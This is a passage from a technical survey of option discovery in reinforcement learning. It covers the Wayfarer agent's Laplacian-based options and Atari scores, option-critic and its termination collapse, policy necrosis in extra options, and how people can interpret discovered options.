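The main network learns from the game's points. It estimates a value for each of the 18 joystick moves and each of the ten options, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. If that is an option, the skill network picks the moves until the option ends, which happens with probability 0.2 after every step. Each step lasts four frames and the game runs at 60 frames a second, so an option lasts five steps, or a third of a second, on average. To cross a room, the agent has to choose options many times in a row.

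All three networks learn together from a single copy of the game. The agent stores its last million steps, and after every four new steps, each network makes one update using a sample of the stored steps. The discovery cycle runs continuously. The main network's choices determine which screens the agent sees, and those screens refine the eigenfunctions, which changes the options' rewards and therefore where the agent goes next.

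Because the data keeps changing, Lintunen and Machado adjusted ALLO in two ways. When the agent reaches a new room, the network can produce extreme outputs for the unfamiliar screens and violate the constraint that the square of each output averages 1. Gomez and colleagues had steadily increased the penalty for such violations during training, which here would amplify the errors. Wayfarer instead keeps the penalty's weight fixed at 0.5. It also passes each output through the function

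$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which turns 100 into about 4.6 but barely changes values near 0. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced this function for the agent DreamerV3, which uses it to cope with rewards and observations of very different sizes. The proof that ALLO settles on the right eigenfunctions assumes a penalty weight above 2, so it does not cover Wayfarer's settings.

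### Slow changes that the agent cannot control

ALLO looks for whatever changes most slowly from one observation to the next. In a maze, that is usually the agent's position, but in a video game it may be a timer or passing traffic, which the agent's actions don't affect.

For example, suppose an agent moves left or right at random in a corridor of ten cells while a clock counts down 1,000 steps. When functions are scaled so that their average square is 1, the smoothest function of position has an average squared change of about 0.098 per step, compared with about 0.00001 for the smoothest function of the clock. In fact, 99 functions of the clock change less than the smoothest function of position, including some that rise and fall several times during the countdown. An agent that learned five eigenfunctions would therefore learn only functions of the clock. The resulting eigenpurposes would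 reward moving left and moving right equally, so the agent would learn no useful options.

Lintunen and Machado avoid this with what they call agent-centric regularisation. The representation network gets a second task, which is to look at two observations from the same episode and predict the move the agent made just after the earlier one. If $x_t$ and $x_{t+\Delta}$ are the two observations and $a_t$ is the move, training minimises

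$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(a_t \mid x_t, x_{t+\Delta})\right]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. The gap $\Delta$ varies at random and averages about ten steps, except near the end of an episode. Knowing that a car has moved does not help the network guess whether the player pressed up or down, whereas knowing that the player's character has moved does. The prediction task therefore favours features that the agent's moves affect. The layers that process the screen learn from both tasks, so ALLO receives a description of the game in which those features are prominent.

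In Freeway, the most smoothly varying eigenfunction followed the two slowest cars without this task and the chicken's height on the screen with it.

This remedy isn't guaranteed to work, because the screen-processing layers also learn from ALLO and may keep information about a timer. The training examples can also be wrong, because Wayfarer plays with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe MEME, an agent that also learns to predict its own moves. Its average score fell slightly with sticky actions, which they attribute to mislabelled moves.

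### How the agent learns what an option is worth

The main network learns the value of an option from the same target as the value of a single move. In simplified form, if the agent makes a choice at time $t$, the target for its value is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \gamma^3 \max_{c}\, Q(s_{t+3}, c)$$

where $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c$ ranges over all 28 choices. The target always looks three steps ahead, however long the option runs, whereas the inter-option update waits until the option ends.

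About half of Wayfarer's options ($0.8^3 \approx 51\%$) are still running after three steps. Wayfarer computes their targets as if the agent could choose again immediately, although it has to wait until the option ends. This allows one learning rule for both options and moves, but it loses an advantage that options had in the 1999 article, where a single update could carry value across a whole room. In Wayfarer, an update carries value back only three steps.

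The main network is based on IQN, a version of the deep Q-network that estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. It also uses parts of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network. One of these parts is a noisy network, which adds random noise to its weights and learns how much to add. The noise sometimes gives the highest estimate to a choice that would otherwise rank lower, so the agent explores moves and options without a separate rule.

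### The ten games and how the agents played them

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) picked these ten games in *Agent57* because progress on them had been unusually slow. Their agent was the first to beat a human reference score in all 57 games of the standard Atari collection. Six of the ten games are hard to explore, and the other four require an agent to connect rewards with much earlier decisions.

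Lintunen and Machado used one configuration for all ten games. They trained five agents on each game for 200 million frames per agent, about 39 days of continuous play. A run's score is its average over the last tenth of training. They compared Wayfarer with published results for Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model.

These agents did not all play under the same conditions:

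| | Rainbow and IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the game | One | Several in parallel | One |
| Sticky actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information about lost lives | Yes | Not compared | Only what the screen shows |
| Joystick moves | Only those with an effect in the game | Not compared | All 18 |
| Runs per game | 5 | 4 to 6 | 5 |

The differences between Wayfarer and the two single-copy agents probably favour Rainbow and IQN, as Lintunen and Machado note. An agent that receives a signal when it loses a life can more easily learn to stay alive, and one with fewer available actions has less to explore.

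### Scores game by game

The table gives each agent's average score. The last two rows summarise the results on a human-normalised scale, where 0 is a random player's score and 1 is the human reference score.

| Game | Random | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
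| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
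| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |
| Normalised median | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Normalised mean | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Wayfarer has by far the highest median, but its mean is only slightly above those of Rainbow and IQN and a little below DreamerV3's. With ten games, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth best results. For Wayfarer, these are Private Eye (0.49) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.88), two of the games in which options helped it most. Skiing, at −0.99, lowers Wayfarer's mean, while Beam Rider raises DreamerV3's considerably, because DreamerV3 scored more than twice as much as the human reference there. Lintunen and Machado also report an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and was 0.65 for Wayfarer.

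In Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer scored more than twice as much as DreamerV3 and about ten times as much as h-DQN, while Rainbow and IQN scored almost nothing. Methods without options can also get this far. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) gave Rainbow a bonus for novel screens. With sticky actions and 200 million frames, three kinds of bonus each brought it close to 5,000 points. However, they had tuned the bonuses on this game, and they found no visible benefit over ordinary random exploration in other hard games, including Private Eye and Venture.

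Wayfarer's scores in Montezuma's Revenge also tended to level off early. Lintunen and Machado suspect that the network's weights grew during training, so that later corrections changed the network less. When they held the size of the weights fixed, Wayfarer averaged over 7,000 points.

In Private Eye, where a detective searches a city for stolen items, Wayfarer scored about 200 times as much as Rainbow or IQN. Its lead over DreamerV3 is less certain. Wayfarer's average was about 8,000 points higher, but the median run of each agent scored about 40,000, so the gap comes from the weaker runs.

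Wayfarer's clearest success is Venture, where it scored well above the human reference. DreamerV3 and Rainbow scored 0, and IQN reached 435. Wayfarer also beat the 1,135 that Mila lists for HNEO, which learned from many copies of the game.

Wayfarer did worst relative to the other agents on Beam Rider, a shooting game. It scored less than a third as much as Rainbow and slightly less than the original deep Q-network, which scored 5,882. Taïga and colleagues class Beam Rider as easy to explore, so options can add little there. That explains a lack of improvement but not such a low score, which may come from the stricter playing conditions or from having to learn ten more choices.

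Five-step options do not solve the problem of delayed reward in Skiing. As Badia and colleagues explain, the only reward comes at the end of the run. It depends on the time taken, with five seconds added for every missed gate. A discount of 0.99 multiplies a reward 1,000 steps away by about 0.00004, so the final penalty hardly affects early decisions. Because discounting shrinks a later penalty more, a slow run can have a slightly higher discounted return than a fast one. This may be why Wayfarer did much worse than a random player. Agent57 used a discount as high as 0.9999 and needed 78 billion frames to beat the human score.

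None of the four agents scored above zero in Pitfall!, where an explorer runs through a jungle past pits and other hazards. Wayfarer discovered options that crossed some of these obstacles, but an agent may have to make hundreds of correct moves before it earns any points, and it loses points along the way.

In the remaining games, Wayfarer did no better than the others. It matched IQN in Solaris, where DreamerV3 scored three times as high, and all four agents did about equally well in Freeway and Pong. In Surround, Wayfarer scored slightly above the human reference but below Rainbow and DreamerV3.

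When Lintunen and Machado scored the whole learning curve instead of its last tenth, Wayfarer did about as well as DreamerV3 or better on every summary measure. Wayfarer probably reached its scores earlier in training than DreamerV3 did.

Their claim to the best results applies to agents that learn from a single copy of the game. MEME, which gathers experience from many copies at once, also trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Kapturowski and colleagues report scores above Wayfarer's in eight of the ten games. MEME scored 90,596 in Private Eye, 54,395 in Beam Rider and −3,339 in Skiing, which is better than the human reference. It averaged 236 in Pitfall!, though its runs varied widely. Wayfarer was ahead in Montezuma's Revenge, where MEME scored 2,890, and slightly ahead in Pong. MEME has no options. It trains a family of 32 policies with different discounts and novelty bonuses,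 and its memory reaches back further than the last few frames.

### What changed when a part was missing

Comparing Wayfarer with Rainbow and IQN cannot show how much the options contribute, because the playing conditions differ and Wayfarer has other parts that they lack. Lintunen and Machado therefore trained four versions of Wayfarer, each with something removed, under the same conditions. They ran each version three times on each game, for 100 million frames per run.

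| Missing part | What the agent did instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Chose only among the 18 moves | The full agent's median was 2.51 times as high, its interquartile mean 1.44 times and its mean 1.21 times |
| Action prediction | Learned eigenfunctions without the second task | Worse than the full agent |
| Option values | Used options only in random exploration, as DCEO does | Competitive in the games hardest to explore, worse overall |
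| Noisy network | Learned option values, but explored by making random choices at a fixed rate | Worse than the full agent |

The version without options is a fair baseline, because Lintunen and Machado tuned its noise level on the same ten games. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the summary statistic. A ratio of medians can be large if options raise the score in one or two middle-ranked games from near zero, and Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are games of this kind. The mean, which counts all ten games equally, rose by only about a fifth.

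Three runs are too few to trust the result in any single game. If an agent finds the first important item in Private Eye in half of its runs, all three runs would miss it in one experiment out of eight, and the agent would appear unable to explore the game. Pooling the ten games gives 30 runs per version, enough to make it likely that options improved Wayfarer's overall performance on these games. The pooled results are much weaker evidence about how options did so.

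The evidence better supports the explanation that options help with exploration. In the games that are hardest to explore, an agent that only ran options at random, and never learned their values, did about as well as the full Wayfarer. Most of the benefit in those games therefore seems to come from where the options take the agent.

The evidence on credit assignment is less direct. The full Wayfarer clearly does better than the version without option values, but that version also explores by random choices instead of a noisy network, so two things differ. A cleaner comparison is between that version and the one without a noisy network, since both explore by random choices and only one learns option values. The difference there was small, and Lintunen and Machado write only that learning option values "plausibly improves aggregate performance slightly". They took the schedule for the random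 choices from earlier work instead of tuning it, so both versions may be weaker than they could be.

The other evidence for credit assignment, described in the paper as anecdotal, is that a handful of options in sequence can reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, which takes about 70 single moves. If the agent chose only options and they lasted their average five steps, it would need about 14 choices, still far fewer than 70. The main network also tended to prefer options in recently discovered rooms. This fits either explanation, since options could be helping the agent get further into a new room or learn which choices had led to reward there.

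In their grid test, Kotamreddy and Machado had the agent learn option values while taking only primitive actions. The same test would separate the two effects in Atari as well.

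## Option-critic: learning options from reward

Laplacian methods derive options from how states connect, and the agent uses the task's reward only to decide when to run them. Option-critic, the main alternative, uses the reward to shape the options themselves. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an agent that adjusts each option's policy and termination function in whatever direction increases the return. The designer only has to choose how many options to use.

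### Adjusting options to increase the return

Option-critic builds on policy gradient methods, which represent a policy with numerical parameters, estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected return, and adjust the parameters to increase it. Actions that turn out better than expected in a state become more likely there.

In option-critic, every option $o$ can start in any state. It has a policy $\pi_o$ with parameters $\theta$ and a termination function $\beta_o$ with parameters $\psi$. While the option runs, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

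$$Q_U(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[U(s',o)\right]$$

where the average is over the possible next states $s'$, and $U(s',o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ still running, as in intra-option learning. Bacon and colleagues proved that the return $J$ changes with $\theta$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a)$$

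Here $d(s,o)$ is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in $s$ while running $o$. An action therefore becomes more likely if it is good for the whole task, including whatever the agent does after the option ends.

The rule for termination comes from $U$, which averages the value of continuing, $Q(s',o)$, and the value of choosing again, $V(s')$, according to the termination probability. Suppose that continuing the option is worth 0.4 and choosing again is worth 0.5. Raising the termination probability by 0.1 then adds $0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.4) = 0.01$ to the value. Over all states and options, the effect is

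$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi} = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \psi}\, \left[Q(s',o) - V(s')\right]$$

where $d$ now counts arrivals in $s'$ with $o$ running. The bracket is the option's advantage. Where it is negative, the option becomes more likely to end. This is a gradual version of the interruption rule from 1999.

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid. The goal was in the eastern doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Across 350 runs, option-critic learned the original task about as fast as agents without options and recovered faster when the goal moved. Its options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) describe the main result as a scaling effect, in which agents with more options reach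 the goal faster.

With eight options learned from pixels, option-critic also beat the original deep Q-network in three of four Atari games. But it cannot improve its options until the agent finds some reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this reliance on an informative reward a main weakness in their survey, and Lintunen and Machado give it as their reason for building Wayfarer's options from observations instead.

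### Why the options shrink to single steps

Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options became shorter during training. They expected this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so the return gives the agent no reason to keep an option running.

If $V(s')$ is the value of the best option in $s'$, the termination rule also never lowers an option's termination probability. The best option has an advantage of zero, so its probability stays the same, while every other option has a negative advantage and becomes more likely to end. Because value estimates fluctuate during learning, each option is sometimes rated below the best in a state, and its termination probability rises each time. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) attributes the collapse partly to this noise. Klissarov and colleagues describe another form of collapse,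 in which the agent runs a single option for whole episodes.

In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to every advantage, so that an option almost as good as the best one would continue. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave this margin a justification. They assume that choosing an option takes computation while following one is nearly free, and charge the agent a deliberation cost $\eta$ each time an option ends. In the termination gradient, the charge turns the advantage into

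$$Q(s',o) - V(s') + \eta$$

An option therefore ends only if choosing again is worth at least $\eta$ more than continuing. Longer options spread this penalty over more steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step has a discounted length of about 9 steps, so the penalty averages about $\eta/9$ per step.

Without the charge, the termination probability in Atari games rose quickly to 100%. Setting $\eta = 0.02$ and counting only the immediate charge raised the score from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero, from 1,950 to 5,400 in Asterix and from 512 to 880 in Amidar, but only from 395 to 430 in Breakout. Increasing $\eta$ to 0.03 cut the Hero score to 13,490 and the Asterix score to 3,000. When Harb and colleagues also counted future charges, the Asterix score ranged from 700 to 8,700 across six values of $\eta$. The right value of $\eta$ depends on the size of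 a game's rewards, so the designer has to tune it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoided this tuning by training options to end in a small, predictable set of states, rather than training termination on reward. The options' policies still learn from reward.

### The eigenoption-critic

Option-critic's options tend to suit the task that produced them, while eigenoptions ignore the task. Liu, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *The Eigenoption-Critic Framework*, combined the two by training each option's policy on a mixture of rewards:

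$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{eigenpurpose}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is option-critic, and with $\alpha = 1$ the option policies learn only from eigenpurposes. The policy over options always learns from the task's reward. In the six-state example, the reversed second eigenvector gives a reward of 0.52 for crossing from state 3 to state 4. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the option's reward for that step is 0.39 even if the agent has never found the goal.

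Liu and colleagues moved the goal in the four-room grid every 1,000 episodes without telling the agent. Option-critic did best on the first goal, given enough experience, and the hybrid did better on most later ones. The best setting was $\alpha = 0.75$. They also tested the hybrid in Pinball, where positions are continuous. There they estimated each eigenvector's value at a new position from the 15 nearest positions the agent had already visited. Option-critic was again ahead only until the goal moved.

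The hybrid keeps option-critic's termination rule, which it computes from the task's reward alone. Its options could therefore still collapse in the same way, and Liu and colleagues do not report how long the options lasted.

### Ending every option after one step

Liu and Jing tested whether the length of options explains why several work better than one. In the four-room grid, they forced every option to end after one step, so the agent chose an option again in every state. Any remaining advantage of having several options could not come from their length.

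They trained agents for 1,000 episodes with a reward of −1 per step, then froze them and calculated exactly how many steps they would need to reach the goal. Inside the options, the frozen agents made no random moves. The calculation stops at 1,000 steps, so a number near 1,000 means that the agent almost never arrives. These are averages over 350 runs and five versions of the grid, which differ in how often a move fails or teleports the agent to a random cell:

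| Options | Learned termination | Forced to end every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The benefit of extra options survived almost unchanged, and none of the small differences between the columns was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Liu and Jing also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose the agent always picks the option with the highest estimated value, and the termination rule uses the same estimates. If the current option is the best, ending it makes no difference because the agent picks it again. If it isn't, the rule ends it. Either way, the agent behaves as if every option ended at every step.

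The learned termination rule can do harm if the agent explores. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while another always pays 0.5. The agent tries the better option twice and, with probability 1/16, gets 0 both times. It should try that option again, since two trials are little evidence. But the termination rule compares only the estimates, 0 and 0.5, and keeps the worse option running forever, at an average loss of 0.25 per step. If options end at every step, the agent tries the better option again, and its total loss grows only with the logarithm of time. The 1999 proof that interruption never makes a policy worse does not cover this case, because it applies only to exact values.

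Liu and Jing also construct a case in which learned termination helps, because the same rule saves the agent from testing an option that really is worse. In the original version of the task, with a reward only at the goal, learned termination cut the steps needed during training by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and raised them by 11% to 37% with eight. The paper's claim that learned termination contributes nothing is therefore too strong for two options, but learned termination cannot explain why eight options beat one.

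### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing attributed the benefit of extra options to a fault within each option. Option-critic applies a softmax to a list of preferences $w$, so the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $e^{w(a)/\tau}$. The original grid experiment set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.001 and the step size to 0.25, which together multiply every advantage by 250.

Suppose an option starts with equal probabilities for the four moves, and the agent first estimates that one move is 0.008 better than average. After one update, that move has a probability of about 71%. If the estimate is 0.032, the probability is about 99.9%. The option then almost never tries another move in that state, and further updates barely change this because they shrink as the probability approaches 100%. The first estimates are mostly guesswork, so the choice of move is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call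 this policy necrosis, and they call an option necrotic in a state where it has settled on a move that no optimal policy would make.

To test the explanation, they trained agents for 500 episodes with a reward only at the goal, then made two copies of each. One copy continued as before. The other made a random move 10% of the time while running an option. They evaluated both copies without random moves, so any difference came from what the agents had learned. The next table gives the expected steps to the goal. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment in which options ended at every step and any random moves began at the start of training.

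| Options | Goal reward, no random moves | Goal reward, random moves from episode 500 | Cost per step, no random moves | Cost per step, random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Random moves improved the single-option agent in all 350 runs. This agent is in effect an agent without options, since it has nothing to choose between. With random moves, it did as well as an agent with eight options and no random moves. Among agents that made random moves, extra options made performance slightly worse, probably because each option learned from less of the experience and the agent had to learn which one to pick.

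The same failure occurred with neural networks in two continuous versions of the grid. Agents with one option averaged 977 and 970 steps. Occasional random moves reduced these averages to 299 and 250, and a bonus for keeping the policy varied reduced them to 207 and 156. One version used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure does not depend on an extremely low temperature.

### What the extra options contribute

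Liu and Jing then counted the states in which each option was necrotic, using the reward of −1 per step and the version of the grid with the most teleporting. A typical option was necrotic in 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, and the number of steps also fell.

These figures are almost exactly what chance would produce. In 65 of the 103 cells, two of the four moves lead towards the goal, and in the other 38 only one does. An option that picked one random move for each cell and kept it would, on average, be wrong in half of the first group and three quarters of the second, or 59.2% of all cells.

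| Options | States where every option fails, measured | The same share if options picked moves at random | Expected steps, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 220.5 |

Liu and Jing estimate a chance rate of 1.5% for eight options and conclude that the options' failures overlap somewhat. Their estimate treats every cell as equally easy to get wrong, and the overlap disappears after allowing for the number of correct moves in each cell. In this experiment, the options had apparently learned nothing about where the goal was. The policy over options instead learned which option happened to point the right way, and even with eight options it picked a failing one in 43% of states when a working one was available. With a reward only at the goal, the typical option did a little better and was necrotic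 in about half the states.

### An earlier test on simulated robots

Seven years earlier, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) had also asked which supposed benefits of hierarchy were real, in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze or push blocks. Agents with two levels of control solved these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

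To separate exploration from learning, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent alongside a two-level one and took 30% of its training data from the two-level agent's experience. The ordinary agent learned about as well as the two-level agent in three of the four tasks and slightly worse in the fourth, provided its updates summed rewards over several steps. Most of the ordinary agent's disadvantage therefore came from a lack of good experience.

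They then built agents that explored like a two-level agent but had no higher-level policy. One trained five policies on the task's reward and every few steps picked one of them at random to act. Another switched at random between a policy for the task and a policy for reaching random places. Each matched the two-level agents in three of the four tasks.

Nachum and colleagues, like Liu and Jing, attribute most of hierarchy's benefit to exploration, but the two groups disagree about whether an agent has to keep the same behaviour for several steps. In the robot tasks, keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. The difference probably comes from how the agents chose what to do. Nachum and colleagues' agents switched at random, so switching at every step would mix conflicting movements. Liu and Jing's agents picked the best-looking option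 90% of the time, so they would mostly pick the same one again even when choosing at every step.

### How far the results reach

Liu and Jing never moved the goal, so they did not test the advantage Bacon and colleagues emphasised, faster recovery when the goal changes. Liu and Jing's results may also not fully apply to option-critic's Atari agents, which already received a bonus for keeping their policies varied.

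How long an option runs sometimes matters even when options are learned from reward. In *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, a 2020 study of simulated robot arms, agents that could keep an option running did better than agents that chose among several policies again at every step, especially at stacking objects. Pushing the agents to switch options less often brought little further improvement when they learned from scratch.

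Length matters more clearly for options trained with their own reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning By Discovering Intrinsic Options* (2021) trains options to behave in ways that a network can tell apart. Cutting these options to one step slowed learning in two robot tasks and prevented it in two others. They did not come from the Laplacian either, but they show that the forced-termination result does not hold for options in general.

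Liu and Jing cite Laplacian options but do not test them. Their theory does not cover these options either, because it concerns a termination rule that maximises the task's return. An eigenoption instead ends when it has no more eigenpurpose to gain, and Wayfarer's options end at random with a fixed probability. Necrosis is also less likely in Wayfarer, because its options learn from stored experience that includes other options' moves. In the grid tests by Machado and colleagues, more eigenoptions improved exploration even though every option already had a correct policy, so the extra options cannot have been compensating for faulty ones.

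Wayfarer's gain over its version without options is harder to interpret. That version was a fair baseline, but Lintunen and Machado did not test a version in which the same discovered options end after one step. That test would show how much of the gain depends on the options lasting longer.

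## What people can read from discovered options

Scores measure how much options help an agent, but people who build or supervise the agent may also want to understand the options. Understanding an option might mean being able to say what it does, explain why the algorithm made it, or predict from it what the agent will do next. A person can do one of these without the others. For example, a viewer may see that an option moves a chicken up the screen without knowing which eigenvector produced it, and knowing both is not enough to predict when the agent will choose that option.

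### Describing what an option does

Researchers usually run an option, watch where the character goes and describe the behaviour. In their 2017 paper, Machado and colleagues could not tell which of the 1,024 options for each Atari game should come first, so they analysed all of them.

In Freeway, some options took the chicken to a particular lane of the road, where it tended to stay. Option 445 scored 28 points, close to the human reference of 29.6, although the method never used the game's reward. But a person had to use the scores to find it. The game rewards crossing the road, so it is not very surprising that one of 1,024 directions amounts to moving up, and an agent that has seen no reward cannot tell which one. In Montezuma's Revenge, options led the agent toward staircases, ropes and doors, and Machado and colleagues found them very similar to the subgoals that h-DQN's designers had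 chosen by hand. For all of these options, the agent chose each move by looking one step ahead in the emulator rather than by following a learned policy.

Wayfarer's options are learned policies, and Lintunen and Machado describe several of them. In Pitfall!, after 20% of training, one option travelled left across a deadly puddle. Another travelled right, crossing holes in the ground and climbing back up whenever it fell in, and a third went underground. In Private Eye, a single option steered the detective through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes while avoiding dead ends. After 6% of training, it already reached a gun that is important to the case. Getting there takes about 600 correct moves in sequence.

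Two options from Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms the agent had never visited. Lintunen and Machado took them from 0.4% of the way through training, when the agent had seen only the first room. One moved right and down ladders, and did the same in the next room. The other moved left along ropes, and in a later room it also moved toward a pole that looked like a rope. Both avoided skulls in the new rooms. This is good evidence that a description of an option can hold outside the room it was based on, although it covers only two of the ten options.

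For Pitfall! and Private Eye, Lintunen and Machado switched off termination so that each behaviour could play out. In normal play, an option lasts five steps on average and has about a 1% chance of lasting even 20, while two minutes of play takes about 1,800 steps. To reach the gun in normal play, the agent would have to choose the same option about 120 times in a row. The clips are therefore good evidence of what the options had learned but weak evidence of how the agent plays. In Pitfall!, for instance, the agent had options that crossed the hazards but still averaged a score of −3.

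In simulated bodies, the descriptions are of postures. Chandrasekar and Machado ran the two behaviours from the first eigenfunction, one for each direction:

| Body | One direction | The other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Hops forward | Turns upside down |
| Four-legged robot | Stands upright | Ends up on its back |
| Two-legged walker | Headstand facing forward | Headstand facing backward |

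Other eigenfunctions produced backflips, splits and sitting on the hindquarters. The two directions had opposite effects in every run, but the postures varied with the run and the dataset. Few designers would have included a headstand among the skills a walking robot needs, though it is easy to describe.

A correct description of an option can also leave out what matters most. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning By Discovering Intrinsic Options*, whose options do not come from the Laplacian, includes pictures of four options for a robot that has to kick a ball into a goal. Three of them turn right, but one of these turns so fast that the robot tips over and cannot recover. A supervisor who relied on the description "turn right" would not know that one of the three ends the attempt.

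### Explaining an option by its eigenvector

In a small grid, a person can explain every move of an eigenoption by plotting its eigenvector as heights over the grid, because all the rewards can be read from the plot. In the four-room grid, the plot of the second eigenvector slopes up from one outer corner to the opposite one, which shows why its option goes through doorways without stopping at them.

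This explanation involves only how states connect. In h-DQN, a designer specifies a ladder option because they think the ladder is worth reaching. The second eigenoption, which leads to the opposite corner, exists because no other non-constant pattern varies more smoothly over the grid, not because anyone thought that corner would be useful.

When the agent learns its representation as it plays, the explanation of an option also depends on when in training it is written. The gun-finding option in Private Eye began with random movement, then covered more and more of the city, and finally reached the gun. Its reward was always the change in the value of the smoothest non-constant eigenfunction, but the network's estimate of that eigenfunction kept changing.

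### Attribution maps

A video game has no floor plan on which to plot an eigenfunction. An attribution map shows instead which parts of the screen the eigenfunction depends on. Lintunen and Machado made such maps with a method by Jacob Hilton, which works in four steps:

1. Take observations from the agent's stored experience and compute the matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the pixels vary together.
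2. For each observation, compute how much the eigenfunction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Average the products of these sensitivities into a second matrix, $\Gamma$.
3. Look for a small number of pixel patterns that account for most of the variation that affects the eigenfunction.
4. Draw each pattern as an image.

If $P$ is the projection that keeps only the chosen patterns, the third step approximately minimises

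$$\text{Tr}\left((I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)^\top\,\Gamma\right)$$

which measures how much relevant variation the projection discards.

Suppose a screen has two pixels that vary independently. The first has a variance of 100, but the eigenfunction does not depend on it. The second has a variance of 1, and the eigenfunction changes by 2 for each unit change in it. Discarding the first pixel gives an error of $100 \times 0^2 = 0$, and discarding the second gives an error of $1 \times 2^2 = 4$, so the method keeps the second. Principal component analysis, which is based only on how much pixels vary, would keep the first.

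The maps were most useful in Freeway, where they showed that without Wayfarer's action-prediction task, the smoothest eigenfunction followed two cars instead of the chicken. Before running an option trained on that eigenfunction, a person can see from the map that the option is useless and why, whereas a low score would not reveal the cause.

The maps for Montezuma's Revenge are harder to interpret. In three of the early rooms, they highlighted keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display. Lintunen and Machado suggest that a change in one of these often opens up or closes off part of the game, so it may mark a passage between weakly connected regions. However, they computed each map for all the eigenfunctions together, so a map cannot show which option depends on the key. The maps also don't show whether an eigenfunction that depends on a skull would produce an option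 that approaches the skull or one that avoids it.

When the method keeps several patterns, different sets can describe the same variation equally well, so a single image may not be meaningful on its own.

### Why the same environment can give different options

Eigenvectors have a similar ambiguity because their signs are arbitrary. Eigenoptions use both signs, so this affects only how the options are numbered. If someone trains Wayfarer twice on the same game, option 8 in one run may behave like option 9 in the other, so a person has to name the options again after each run.

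Repeated eigenvalues make discovered options harder to interpret. In an open room of 10 by 10 cells, the left-to-right and bottom-to-top eigenvectors of $L$ share an eigenvalue of about 0.098. Any mixture of the two is therefore also an eigenvector, and the algorithm may return any of these eigenvectors.

The mixture determines where the option ends. With the pure left-to-right eigenvector, the option moves right and can end anywhere along the right-hand wall, because moving up or down the wall earns nothing. Adding even a little of the other eigenvector makes every upward step earn a small reward, so the option continues to the top right corner. A person might therefore call the option from one run "go right" and the option from another run "go to the corner".

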